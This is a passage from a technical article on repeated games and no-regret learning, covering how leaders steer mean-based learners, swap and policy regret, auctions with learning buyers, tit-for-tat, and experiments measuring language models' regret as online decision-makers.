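In a constant-sum game, where the two payoffs always add up to the same number, the leader can't average more than the Stackelberg value in the long run, because low regret keeps the learner's average payoff from falling much below its minimax value. Over a finite number of rounds, the leader can still earn more than the Stackelberg value, by at most the learner's total regret. Guo and Mu (2023), in *The Optimal Strategy against Hedge Algorithm in Repeated Games*, work out how to do this against exponential weights in zero-sum games with two actions per player. If the leader always best-responds to the learner's probabilities, which it can compute, play soon settles into a repeating cycle. Except for a short stretch at the end of the game, the most profitable sequence has the same cycle length but different moves. In 10,000 rounds of matching pennies, best-responding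 earns only about 30 points more than an even split.

A learner with only two actions, Left and Right, is also safe in any game. It could replace Left with Right everywhere, which means always playing Right. It could instead always play Left, or exchange the two actions everywhere. The exchange gains exactly the sum of what the other two changes gain. If the learner has low regret against both fixed actions, none of these changes can gain much.

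With three actions, this is no longer true. In the example, the leader played Down in all 4,500 rounds in which the learner played Right. Mid would have earned 4,500 more points in those rounds. Ordinary regret does not capture this because it also counts the early rounds, when Mid would have lost 1 point each time.

### Protection from low swap regret

Swap regret includes the missed 4,500 points because it is computed separately over the rounds in which the learner played each action. Deng and colleagues prove that a leader's average payoff against a learner with vanishing average swap regret can exceed the Stackelberg value V only by an amount that also vanishes.

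The proof groups the rounds by the learner's action. For each action b, let α be the leader's average mixture over the rounds in which the learner played b. If b is a best response to α, the leader averaged at most V in those rounds, because it could have committed to α and received the response b. If another action would have done better against α by some fixed margin, each of those rounds adds at least that margin, on average, to the learner's swap regret, so they can make up only a vanishing share of the game. If b is nearly a best response, the leader can exceed V only slightly. Summing over the groups bounds the leader's total payoff by VT plus a term that grows more slowly than T.

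In the example, the leader earns nothing when the learner plays Left and loses 2 when it plays Mid. When the learner plays Right, the leader's payoff is −2 or 2, twice what the learner would have gained by playing Mid instead. The leader's total is therefore at most twice the learner's swap regret. The plan reaches this limit, with a total of 9,000 for the leader and a swap regret of 4,500 for the learner.

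According to Rubinstein and Zhao's *Strategizing against No-Regret Learners in First-Price Auctions* (2024), Mansour and colleagues proved the converse in 2022, showing that a learner needs low swap regret to be safe from steering in every ordinary game without private information.

### What the protection costs

Hartline notes that Blum and Mansour found a way to turn any no-regret algorithm into one with low swap regret. The learner runs K copies of the algorithm, one for each action. Copy i proposes probabilities q_i(j) for replacing action i with each action j. The learner then chooses its own probabilities p so that

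$$p(j) = \sum_i p(i)\,q_i(j) \quad\text{for every action } j.$$

With these probabilities, it makes no difference whether the learner draws an action directly or draws a copy and follows its proposal. Copy i receives each round's payoffs multiplied by p(i), so its regret limits what the learner could have gained by replacing action i with any single alternative. Adding the regret bounds of K copies of exponential weights gives

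$$\frac{K\ln K}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8},$$

because the squares of the learner's probabilities never add up to more than 1. At the best rate this is √((KT ln K)/2), which is √K times the bound for ordinary regret. To guarantee the same average, the learner therefore needs K times as many rounds. With 1,000 actions and 10,000 rounds, the limit rises from 186 points to about 5,900, which is too weak to be useful.

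With few actions, the bound on swap regret is small. For the three actions in the example, it is about 257 points, so the leader can expect at most 514 points over 10,000 rounds, compared with 7,850 against ordinary exponential weights.

A player who uses an algorithm with low swap regret can also lose the chance to lead. Brown and colleagues find that when both players use such algorithms, in almost every game without a pure Nash equilibrium, at least one of them could gain an amount proportional to T by committing to its Stackelberg strategy instead. To do this, the player has to know or learn how the other will respond. They also find games in which, against an opponent with low swap regret, some algorithm with only low ordinary regret never does worse than one with low swap regret.

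### Selling to a learning buyer

Braverman and colleagues found the problem first in auctions. In each round, a seller offers one item to a single buyer, whose value for it is drawn afresh at random. The buyer chooses a bid with a no-regret algorithm that keeps separate payoff totals for each possible value. This is a plausible model of advertisers, since an earlier study of bidders on Bing found their behavior largely consistent with no-regret learning. A seller who always sets the best fixed price earns the optimal single-sale revenue in each round, but if the buyer is mean-based, the seller can get almost the buyer's entire value.

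A simplified version with two values shows how. Suppose that in each of 9,000 rounds the item is worth 0.50 or 0.25 to the buyer, with equal probability. The items are worth 3,375 in total. The best fixed price, which can be either 0.25 or 0.50, earns the seller 2,250. Instead, the seller makes two offers, which correspond to two different high bids:

- Offer A is free in rounds 1 to 4,500 and costs 1 afterwards.
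- Offer B starts in round 6,001, is free until round 7,500 and costs 1 afterwards.

For each value, the buyer takes whichever offer has the highest total so far, or buys nothing if both totals are negative.

| Value of the item | What the buyer does | Total value of items | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | takes A in all rounds | 2,250 | 2,250 |
| 0.25 | takes A until round 6,000 | 750 | 750 |
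| 0.25 | takes B in rounds 6,001 to 8,000 | 250 | 250 |

The free items keep the offers attractive long after the price has risen above anything the buyer should pay. In rounds when the item is worth 0.25, the buyer keeps taking offer A until its losses have cancelled its earlier gains, and then the same thing happens with offer B. In rounds when the item is worth 0.50, offer B's total never exceeds offer A's. The seller earns 3,250, or 96% of the items' total value, and more offers of the same kind near the end would bring in most of the rest. The buyer makes no profit but has no regret, since no single bid would have earned it a positive total at either value. At a fixed price of 0.25, it would have made a profit of 1,125.

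Braverman and colleagues prove that one auction of this kind works for every distribution of values, so the seller doesn't need to know the distribution. Cai, Weinberg and colleagues (2023), in *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers*, extend the result to several buyers. Their seller needs to know only that the buyers are mean-based.

The auction depends on getting buyers to bid more than the item is worth to them. In many common auction formats, overbidding is never better than bidding one's value. If the buyer never overbids and the seller must use such a format, the seller's best auction makes winners pay their bids and lowers the minimum bid over time. Depending on the distribution of values, this can earn many times more than the best fixed price, or only a small part of the buyer's value. Braverman and colleagues also construct a no-regret algorithm, similar to Blum and Mansour's, against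 which the seller's optimal strategy is the best fixed price. So the buyer loses because its algorithm is mean-based, and a different no-regret algorithm would prevent the losses.

### Learners with private information

The buyer's private information makes it harder to protect than the learner in the three-action game. Rubinstein and Zhao study two bidders in a first-price auction, in which the higher bidder wins and pays its bid. They show that if the learner's value is fixed and known, an opponent can't get more than the Stackelberg value by steering a mean-based no-regret learner. If the value is private and changes at random, the opponent can get much more in some auctions.

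When the learner has private information, its strategy is a plan that assigns an action to every value it might have. A leader who commits to a mixture faces all these values at once. If the learner checks its swap regret separately for each value, the rounds in each group can differ between values. The leader may then earn a total across groups that no single commitment would earn, and the earlier proof fails.

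Checking whole plans is also difficult because different plans can produce the same pattern of play. Suppose a bidder has either a high or a low value and bids high half the time whichever it has. It may be switching between "always bid high" and "always bid low", or between "bid according to value" and "do the opposite". Replacing one plan with a better one can have very different effects depending on which pair the bidder is using. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, note that this has led to many competing definitions of swap regret. Learners can efficiently keep some of the weaker forms low, but it is unclear whether this protects them. Researchers suspect that the strongest forms are too hard to keep low.

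Their solution, profile swap regret, starts from a record of how often each pair of the two players' choices occurred. It splits the record into pieces, each with one fixed mixture for the learner and one for the leader, and adds up what the learner could have gained by best-responding in each piece. The regret is the smallest total over all possible splits. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that a learner is safe from steering if and only if its average profile swap regret vanishes. Computing this regret exactly from a record of play is NP-hard, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist. They nevertheless give an efficient algorithm that keeps it low and limits the leader's gain over the Stackelberg value to the order of √(dT) points, where d is the dimension of the game.

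This guarantee applies to learners who observe the opponent's actions. A learner who observes only what each of its own choices would have earned needs a stronger condition, low polytope swap regret. Rubinstein and Zhao had earlier proved that this condition is necessary across games with private information if no possible value of that information is too rare. If a learner has high polytope swap regret in one game, a leader can exploit it in some game, but that game may need to give the leader more actions than the original.

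### Predictable or exploitable

Durmann and Kleber argue that mean-based learners are "predictable" but not necessarily exploitable. They calculate that the learner's average loss in the three-action game is at most 1.5√γ + 2γ when e = √γ, which goes to zero as the game gets longer. Because always playing Right would have earned 0, the learner's average regret vanishes too. They argue that anyone who knows a player's algorithm has an advantage over that player, and that being predictable can even help the player, much as committing to a strategy can. They cite studies of contracts and price competition in which both the leader and the mean-based learner do better.

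In the three-action game, most of the leader's gain from steering doesn't come from the learner. Without steering, the leader can do no better than 0, and if it gets 0 by always playing Up, the learner earns 0.1 per round. Over 10,000 rounds, the learner therefore loses at most about 1,000 points from steering, while the leader gains 9,000. The learner would have earned 5,500 points by answering every Up with Left and every Down with Mid, but this isn't what steering took from it, because a leader who expected those answers would never have switched to Down.

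The description fits the auction less well. The buyer also has no regret there, but it pays the seller nearly everything the items are worth to it. The learner's regret alone therefore doesn't show whether both players benefit or the leader takes nearly everything. Durmann and Kleber note that mean-based algorithms seem to be incompatible with low swap regret.

### A Bayesian who suspects a plan

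The counting Bayesian treats the leader's moves as independent draws, so the plan works against it just as it does against follow-the-leader. A small change to its prior defeats the plan. Suppose it gives 99% probability to its usual belief and 1% to the possibility that the leader starts with Up and switches permanently to Down, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of switching in each round. The 5,000 rounds of Up favor the second possibility, because a leader with an unknown fixed frequency of Down would probably have played Down at least once by then. After the first Down, the Bayesian gives about 94% probability to a permanent switch. It plays Mid from the next round on and earns about 5,500 points, while the leader loses about 10,000.

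But a leader who knows this prior can begin with Up, Down, Up. The learner then rules out a permanent switch and is left with only the usual belief, so the original plan again earns almost the same profit.

Modeling the leader's aims is more robust because it explains why the leader would follow such a plan. A Bayesian learner that knows both players' payoffs can see that the leader profits only by playing Down against Right, and that 5,000 rounds of Up make sense as preparation for that. It can decide to answer Up with Left and Down with Mid, and never play Right. If the leader understands this, its best plan is to play Up in every round. The learner then earns 0.1 per round, or 1,000 points over the game.

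To do this, the Bayesian has to know the leader's payoffs, how far ahead the leader plans, and what the leader believes about the Bayesian's rule. The last matters because a leader who expects the Bayesian to play follow-the-leader will still try the switch. Nachbar's result on repeated games suggests that it is hard for both players to hold such beliefs and be right.

A learner that is wrong about the leader's aims can lose many points. Suppose the Bayesian answers the opponent's previous move, playing Left after Up and Mid after Down, and the opponent alternates between Up and Down. The Bayesian then loses 1 point in nearly every round, or about 10,000 in total, while always playing Right would have lost nothing. The opponent loses 1 point per round on average, so a leader with the assumed payoffs wouldn't do this, but one who wants to hurt the learner might. Exponential weights loses at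 most 148 points in expectation against either opponent.

Handina, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* that the leader faces a similar conflict. Their leader receives a possibly wrong prediction of the learner's payoffs. In general, no strategy can guarantee the leader close to the Stackelberg value when the prediction is nearly right and also guarantee it no regret when the prediction is wrong. The theorem doesn't cover a follower who predicts the leader's payoffs, but that follower faces the same choice between trusting its model and protecting itself in case the model is wrong.

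A learner can be harder to steer when its payoffs are secret. Brown and colleagues describe games in which a leader who doesn't know a mean-based learner's payoffs needs exponentially many rounds in its number of actions to find its Stackelberg strategy. Against a learner with low swap regret, polynomially many rounds are enough, because such a learner reveals its best responses sooner. But secrecy didn't help the buyer in the auction, because the seller's offers work without knowledge of how the buyer's values are distributed.

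## Opponents that react: tit-for-tat and policy regret

Some opponents react to the learner's moves without trying to exploit the learner. Against such an opponent, a learner can have no regret and still earn a third of what it could have. The standard example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the learner's previous move. In each round, each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns 0.

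Over 1,000 rounds against tit-for-tat, a learner who always defects earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the others, or 1,004 in total. A learner who always cooperates earns 3,000. Yet the defector has zero regret, because regret is calculated with the opponent's moves held fixed. Tit-for-tat cooperated once and defected 999 times, and always cooperating against those moves would have earned only 3. But tit-for-tat would have cooperated in every round if the learner had. The cooperator has a regret of 2,000, because always defecting against 1,000 cooperative moves would have earned 5,000.

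Every learner with low regret has this problem. Cooperating earns 1 point less than defecting if the opponent defects in that round and 2 points less if it cooperates, and the sum of these losses is the learner's regret, R. Each cooperation also raises the next round's payoff by at most 4 points, so each point of regret adds at most 3 points to the learner's total, which is therefore at most 1,004 + 3R. Exponential weights has regret of at most 93 here, so it earns at most about 1,283 points. Its actual expected total is about 1,100.

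Low swap regret doesn't help, because replacing defections with cooperation never raises the player's payoff if the opponent's moves are held fixed. Fudenberg and Levine note that always defecting meets their consistency standard however the player sorts past rounds into categories. The standard doesn't require players to find out how their own moves affect the opponent's. Fudenberg and Levine consider it most natural when players meet a new, anonymous opponent each round.

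### Policy regret

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, proposed policy regret, which compares the learner with a player who had used one action from the start and faced the opponent's reactions to it. Let u_t(a_1, …, a_t) be the payoff in round t as a function of all the learner's actions so far. Regret and policy regret are then

$$\begin{aligned} R_T &= \max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t(a_1,\dots,a_{t-1},a) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t(a_1,\dots,a_t), \\ P_T &= \max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t(a,\dots,a,a) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t(a_1,\dots,a_t). \end{aligned}$$

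The two are equal if the payoffs don't depend on past actions. Against tit-for-tat they differ widely.

| Learner's plan | Total payoff | Regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 1,004 | 0 | 1,996 |
| Always cooperate | 3,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Alternate, starting with defect | 2,500 | 500 | 500 |

Arora and colleagues point out that a learner can lower its regret either by earning more or by making the alternatives look worse. Suppose that whenever the learner chooses a certain action, the opponent makes every action earn nothing in the next round. A learner who keeps choosing that action has almost no regret, because every alternative also earns nothing after the first round. Similarly, the defector has zero regret because its own defections provoke the opponent's defections, against which cooperation earns 0.

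### A first move that cannot be undone

No algorithm can guarantee low policy regret against every adaptive adversary. In the proof by Arora and colleagues, the adversary picks an action y that the learner plays in round 1 with probability p > 0. Every action has a payoff of 1 in round 1. From round 2 on, every action has a payoff of 0 if the learner began with y and 1 otherwise. Over T rounds, the learner's expected loss is p(T − 1), while a player who always uses another action loses nothing. With two actions, the learner must begin with one of them with probability at least 1/2, so over 1,000 rounds the adversary can force a policy regret of at least 499.5. For a deterministic learner, p = 1 and the policy regret is 999. Ordinary regret is zero in both cases, because all actions have the same payoff within each round.

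Randomizing only halves the loss here, and full feedback doesn't reduce it. The adversary never needs to predict a later move because one early move determines the rest of the game.

A less extreme adversary can exploit a particular algorithm. For example, it can run a copy of EXP3 on the learner's past observations and give each action a reward of 1 minus the copy's current probability of choosing it. If the learner uses EXP3 with two actions, its probabilities approach one half each, so it earns about 1/2 per round. A player who always chooses the same action earns nearly 1 per round in the long run, because the copy shifts probability away from that action.

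### Playing in blocks

A learner can achieve low policy regret if the opponent's reactions depend only on the learner's last m actions. For tit-for-tat, m = 1. Arora and colleagues divide the game into blocks of τ rounds, with τ greater than m, and repeat one action throughout each block. A bandit algorithm such as EXP3 chooses the action for each block and treats the block as a single round, with the block's average payoff as its payoff. After the first m rounds of a block, the opponent's reactions depend only on the current action, so the payoffs are the same as if the learner had always played it.

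If the algorithm's regret over J rounds is at most C√J, the policy regret is at most about

$$C\sqrt{T\tau} + \frac{mT}{\tau}.$$

The first term is the regret over the T/τ blocks, and the second is the most the learner can lose because the opponent remembers earlier blocks. Longer blocks raise the first term and lower the second. With τ proportional to T^(1/3), both are of order T^(2/3). The learner doesn't need to know m, but if it knows m, it can ignore the first m payoffs of each block and give the algorithm only the later ones.

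Against tit-for-tat, EXP3 can choose one move for each of 100 blocks of 10 rounds and ignore the first payoff of each block. The remaining payoffs are all 3 in a cooperative block and 1 in a defecting one. Its regret bound is 833 points. Switching does not lower the total payoff, because each switch to defection gains 4 points in its first round and each switch back loses only 3. The learner therefore earns at least 2,167 points in expectation, about twice as much as exponential weights. It does so by ignoring some of the data in full feedback, which shows in every round that defecting would have earned more against the opponent's current move, but not how much it would reduce the next round's payoff.

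The T^(2/3) rate is the best possible under bandit feedback, even if the opponent only subtracts 1 point whenever the learner changes its action. Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir (2013), in *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries*, prove this with two actions whose payoffs follow the same random walk, except that one is always T^(−1/3) higher. A learner that stays with one action sees only the random walk and learns nothing about which action is better. When it switches, the payoff changes by the T^(−1/3) gap plus a random step of about 1 point.

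Over a million rounds the gap is 0.01, so the learner needs about 10,000 switches to detect it and loses 10,000 points by making them. If it switches much less often, it can only guess which action is better and loses about 5,000 points on average. The paper proves a minimum regret of T^(2/3)/40, or 250 points here. The argument depends on the shared drift. If payoffs are independent draws from fixed distributions, a learner can keep its regret close to order √T with very few switches.

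Under full feedback, the learner sees the gap without switching, and known algorithms keep regret, including switching costs, to order √T. But an opponent who remembers two rounds can force regret of order T^(2/3) even with full feedback. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues concluded that a learner needs more than infrequent switching to deal with an opponent with memory. The table shows how the best achievable policy regret grows, ignoring logarithmic factors, as known after their paper.

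| Opponent | Full feedback | Bandit feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the learner's actions | √T | √T |
| Charges for each switch | √T | T^(2/3) |
| Remembers one round | between √T and T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) |
| Remembers two or more rounds, up to a fixed limit | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) |
| Remembers everything | T | T |

### When the two kinds of regret conflict

A learner sometimes has to choose between low policy regret and low ordinary regret, so policy regret is not just a stricter version of ordinary regret. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) proves this using an example with two actions, 0 and 1. In the simplest form of the example, if the learner played 1 in each of the previous two rounds, action 1 gives a reward of 1/2 and action 0 gives a reward of 1. Otherwise both actions give 0.

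A learner who always plays 1 earns 1/2 per round and has no policy regret. Its ordinary regret grows by 1/2 per round, because action 0 would have earned 1 each time. A learner who repeats the cycle 1, 1, 0 has no ordinary regret, because it plays the better action whenever either action would earn anything. But it earns only 1/3 per round, so its policy regret grows by 1/6 per round. Over 10,000 rounds, a learner with ordinary regret R has a policy regret of at least about 1,667 − R/3, so the two can't both be low.

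The 2018 paper suggests that such payoffs may not arise when the opponent pursues its own interests. It proves that if both players use stable no-regret algorithms, both also have low policy regret. An algorithm is stable if different outcomes in the last few rounds would hardly change its probabilities. Exponential weights and EXP3 are stable because they react slowly. Over time, play between two learners with low policy regret approaches what the paper calls a policy equilibrium, in which neither player could gain by switching to a fixed action, even allowing for the other's reaction.

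Tit-for-tat isn't stable, and it creates the same conflict between low regret and low policy regret as the paper's example. A learner with regret R earns at most 1,004 + 3R against tit-for-tat, so the learner's policy regret is at least 1,996 − 3R. The theorem rules out this conflict by assuming that opponents barely react to recent moves. When two exponential weights learners play the prisoner's dilemma, both end up defecting and earning about 1 per round. Mutual cooperation would have earned them 3 per round, but both have low policy regret because neither could have changed the other's behavior much by acting differently for a few rounds.

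### Stronger benchmarks and longer memories

Policy regret usually compares the learner with a single repeated action, which can be a weak benchmark. Suppose the opponent in the prisoner's dilemma defects only after the learner defects twice in a row. Always cooperating earns 3 per round, but alternating between defection and cooperation averages 4, because the opponent never retaliates.

*Complete Policy Regret Bounds for Tallying Bandits* (Malik, Li and Singh, 2022) compares the learner with the best possible sequence of actions, and shows that this standard can be too demanding even if the opponent's reactions follow a fixed rule. For example, the opponent may reward the learner only after it has played a secret sequence of 20 actions. With two actions to choose from, there are about a million such sequences, and each failed attempt rules out very few of them. The number of rounds needed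 grows exponentially with the length of the opponent's memory.

They do better when an action's payoff depends only on how often the learner played it in the last m rounds, as when a worker tires of a task or a viewer tires of one kind of video. With K actions, their algorithm's regret against the best sequence is of order mK√T.

Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, use a benchmark that can react to the history. Their example is this section's prisoner's dilemma with all payoffs divided by 5. When both players use tit-for-tat, they cooperate throughout. Each has linear ordinary regret, like the cooperator in the table above, but low regret against the reactive benchmark.

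The paper proves that no learner can keep this regret low unless the benchmark strategy changes slowly and both the benchmark and the opponent have imperfect memories. Limiting the opponent's memory to the last round isn't enough if it remembers its own moves as well as the learner's. For example, an opponent that cooperates only if both players cooperated in the previous round will defect forever after a single defection, because each of its defections causes the next. The learner can't restore cooperation by repeating an action for a whole block.

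One of the paper's algorithms handles opponents who change their strategies slowly, remember a fixed number of rounds and play every action with at least some minimum probability after every history. The minimum probability rules out exact tit-for-tat but allows a version with occasional mistakes. If the total change in strategies stays bounded, the algorithm needs a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε⁴ to bring the average regret below ε, so halving the average regret takes 16 times as many rounds.

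A simpler algorithm considers changes to the learner's strategy one round at a time. In simulations of a stag hunt, where two players earn more by hunting a stag together than by each hunting hares, it led players toward the better outcome. With two players and two actions, however, the theorem behind it covers only opponents who cooperate with a probability of at most about 53% after one history and at least about 47% after another, whereas tit-for-tat cooperates with a probability of 100% or 0%, depending on the history.

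Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, studies games with a hidden state, such as a car among human drivers who adjust to how it drives. The learner plays T episodes, each with a fixed number of steps. At the start of each one, it chooses a policy, a rule for acting on what it has observed so far. The paper makes three main assumptions:

- The opponent reacts only to the learner's last m policies, and its reaction rule never changes.
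- Small changes in the learner's policy, as they appear to the opponent, cause only small changes in its response.
- The learner's observations over a few steps reveal enough about the hidden state and how it changes.

Under these assumptions, policy regret is of order √T, apart from logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can improve on this rate. The rate is better than T^(2/3) because the reaction rule is fixed, so data from early episodes remain useful. Among the models of the game and the opponent that fit the data, the algorithm finds the one that allows the highest value, and plays the best policy for that model. It keeps successive policies for up to 2, 4, 8 and so on episodes, but replaces a policy early if new data contradict the model. After each change of policy, it ignores data from the next m − 1 episodes while the opponent adjusts. A mistake has no permanent effect on the learner's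 rewards, because each episode starts afresh and the opponent forgets old policies.

### A Bayesian who expects a reaction

The counting Bayesian believes that its opponent's moves are independent draws, so it defects in every round and earns 1,004 against tit-for-tat. A Bayesian with beliefs over whole strategies can do much better. Suppose it starts with 99% probability on independent draws with an unknown frequency and 1% on tit-for-tat. If it defects in the first ten rounds, it sees one cooperation followed by nine defections. This sequence has probability 1 under tit-for-tat and 1/110 under independent draws, so the probability of tit-for-tat rises to 53%. If the Bayesian then starts to cooperate, its opponent cooperates from the next round on, and it earns 2,983 in total, including 5 for defecting in the last round.

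These gains depend on the prior. Suppose the Bayesian gives 1% prior probability to a grim opponent instead of tit-for-tat. A grim opponent cooperates until the learner's first defection and then defects forever. After the same ten rounds, the Bayesian becomes convinced that its opponent will never cooperate again, so it never tries to cooperate and earns 1,004, even though its opponent is playing tit-for-tat.

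Experimenting can also reduce the Bayesian's payoff. Suppose it knows that its opponent uses one of three strategies: always cooperate, tit-for-tat or grim trigger. It could cooperate until the last round and then defect, or it could defect in rounds 1 and 2 to see whether the opponent retaliates. If the opponent does, the Bayesian cooperates in rounds 3 and 4 to see whether the opponent starts cooperating again.

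| Opponent | Cooperate until the last round | Test by defecting in rounds 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3,002 | 5,000 |
| Tit-for-tat | 3,002 | 2,999 |
| Grim | 3,002 | 1,002 |

The test loses 3 points against tit-for-tat and 2,000 against the grim opponent, but gains 1,998 against one who always cooperates. The Bayesian should therefore run the test only if it thinks an unconditional cooperator is more likely than a grim opponent. Waiting doesn't help, because all three opponents make the same moves as long as the Bayesian cooperates. After 500 rounds of cooperation, its odds between them are the same as in its prior.

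A Bayesian wary enough to skip the test earns 3,002 against the grim opponent. Exponential weights almost certainly defects within the first few rounds and earns about 960 in expectation.

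## Language models tested as online learners

Every learner described so far follows a rule that an opponent could write down. A language model, a program trained to predict the next word of a text, can also make repeated decisions if researchers give it the past rounds and prompt it for the next move. But nobody can work out its decision rule from its internal numbers, so researchers have to measure its regret.

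In an early study, *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo and the open-weight models Mixtral and Llama 3. In each round, the model received the payoffs of all actions in all past rounds and gave a probability for each action, such as 80% and 20%. Its score was the expected payoff under those probabilities. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can state good probabilities, but not whether it can sample actions from them. The researchers told the model to maximize its total payoff and didn't mention regret. Most games had two actions and 25 rounds.

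### Does regret grow more slowly than T?

No finite experiment can show that regret divided by T goes to zero, so Park and colleagues used two other tests. The first counts how often average regret falls from one round to the next. If each step had an independent 50% chance of a fall, the probability of 17 or more falls in the 24 steps of a 25-round game would be about 3%. The second fits a curve of the form T^β to the regret, where β = 1 means linear growth and β = 0.5 means growth like √T.

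Both tests are lenient because a learner with linear regret can pass them. For example, if a learner's regret after t rounds is 0.2t + 1, its average regret falls every round, from 1.2 after the first round to 0.24 after 25, and the fitted β is below 1.

By these tests, the models had sublinear regret on most sequences of random payoffs and of payoffs that followed a straight line or a wave. GPT-4 sometimes had lower regret than exponential weights or follow-the-perturbed-leader, which adds noise to each action's total past payoff and plays the action with the highest result. GPT-4o did worse than both algorithms over 500 rounds when its prompt contained only the totals of past payoffs. The table shows the fitted β.

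| Payoffs | GPT-4o | Exponential weights | Perturbed leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Normal random | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Straight line | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Wave | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

With β = 0.85, ten times as many rounds bring seven times as much regret, so the average falls by only 29%.

The models also had sublinear regret in most repeated games against copies of themselves, including 100 randomly generated games with three or four players. Under bandit feedback, Park and colleagues gave the models the kind of payoff estimates that EXP3 uses. They ran one test with five actions and 100 rounds. In 20% of the runs without these estimates, GPT-4o never played the best action in the second half of the run. This happened in none of the runs with the estimates.

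### Where GPT-4 failed

GPT-4 recognized the pattern in the alternating sequence that defeats follow-the-leader and predicted the next winner. On a 500-round sequence that alternates for 100 or 200 rounds and then favors one action, its regret was negative during the alternating phase. When the prompt contained only the totals, which are also all that the counting Bayesian uses, GPT-4's regret was far higher than that of exponential weights.

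A summary can help in other games. In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025) had groups of language models repeatedly choose routes through a road network with congestion. Play was closer to equilibrium when the prompt summarized past rounds instead of repeating the full transcript. It was also closer to equilibrium and steadier when agents received their regret instead of their payoff.

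Park and colleagues then made the alternating sequence less regular. The better action still changed every round, but its payoff rose gradually from 0 to 0.9, while the other action's payoff varied at random between 0 and 0.1. On this sequence, neither test could rule out linear regret for GPT-4 or the newer GPT-4 Turbo.

The same happened against an adaptive opponent, who saw the announced probabilities and gave 0 to the likelier action and 1 to the other. Hedging by a fixed amount does not protect a learner when the opponent knows which action it favors. A model that always gives one of the actions 80% earns 0.2 per round against this opponent, while the better fixed action averages at least 0.5. Over 25 rounds, the model's regret is therefore at least 7.5 points, compared with an upper bound of 2.9 for exponential weights. GPT-4 sometimes hedged in this way. In one answer from another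 game, it gave 80% to an action that had been better in all five rounds and kept 20% for the other to avoid being predictable.

Failing to rule out linear regret is weaker than demonstrating it, especially in short games. The standard prompt also stated that payoffs did not depend on the model's choices, which is false for this opponent. Unless Park and colleagues changed the prompt for this test, it gave GPT-4 a reason not to look for signs that the opponent was reacting to its choices.

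These models date from 2023 and 2024, and no comparable measurement of regret against an adaptive opponent appears to exist for 2026 models. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (Park and Ozdaglar, July 2026) still cites the 2024 experiment as its evidence that unmodified language models have linear regret when payoffs are not random draws.

### Why a model might follow the perturbed leader

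Park and colleagues hypothesize that the successes may come from training text containing many records of choices, each with noisy evidence about some hidden payoffs followed by the action that is truly best. Their example is a log in which a user clicked on movie A three times, movie B eight times and movie C five times, then named B as their favorite in a survey. The clicks are noisy evidence of the user's real taste, which the survey answer reflects.

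A model that has learned to predict such text perfectly gives each answer its probability under the evidence. If the hidden payoffs and the noise are both normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the hidden payoff of action a after t observations has mean U(a)/(t + 1), where U(a) is the action's total, and standard deviation σ/√(t + 1). Multiplying by t + 1 doesn't change which action is best, so the model's answer has the same distribution as

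$$\arg\max_a \left( U(a) + \sigma\sqrt{t+1}\;\varepsilon(a) \right),$$

where the ε(a) are independent standard normal draws. This is follow-the-perturbed-leader, and also Thompson sampling with a normal prior. Its regret is of order √(T ln K) on every sequence, although the training data came only from situations in which the hidden payoffs never changed.

The argument assumes that the training text has this structure, that its final answers are correct and that the model reproduces the text's distribution exactly. Park and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions may not hold for real models. When they fitted the noise levels to GPT-4's choices, the formula predicted GPT-4's regret well where that regret was sublinear, but not where GPT-4 failed. The alternating sequence is further evidence that the hypothesis is incomplete, because a perturbed leader uses only totals and could not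 have predicted the next winner.

### Training on regret

Park and colleagues also proposed a method, called regret-loss, for training a model directly to have low regret. The training program generates payoff sequences, computes the model's regret on each, and adjusts the model to reduce a weighted average that emphasizes the highest regrets. For example, if the regrets on two sequences are 1 and 3, the plain average is 2, but weighting each regret by its fourth power gives 2.98, almost the maximum. The method needs no examples of correct decisions.

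They applied it to small transformers, the type of network on which language models are built. The trained networks had about the same regret as exponential weights, both on random payoffs and on the two kinds of sequence on which GPT-4 had failed. In repeated games, GPT-4 had lower regret than the trained networks.

For the simplest network, a single attention layer, they proved that the best solution is closely related to online gradient descent. The proof uses one random sequence at a time, without emphasizing worst cases, and the learner chooses points in a ball instead of probabilities. Park and Ozdaglar extend the analysis to probabilities and show that exponential weights, with a learning rate of order 1/√T, is a stationary point of training, meaning a setting at which training stops changing the network. With a loss based on swap regret, Blum and Mansour's algorithm is also a stationary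 point, and each part of the layer acts as one of the copies it uses. Neither theorem shows that training would reach these points.

For full language models, Park, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training LLMs as Better Decision-Making Agents*, have the model make many series of decisions, train it on those with low regret, and repeat. According to Park and Ozdaglar, this helps models adapt in single-agent environments, which is a different problem from facing an opponent who reacts. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) instead rewards each action according to how much regret a poker solver assigns to it, compared with the other available actions.

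### Describing a mixture and drawing from it

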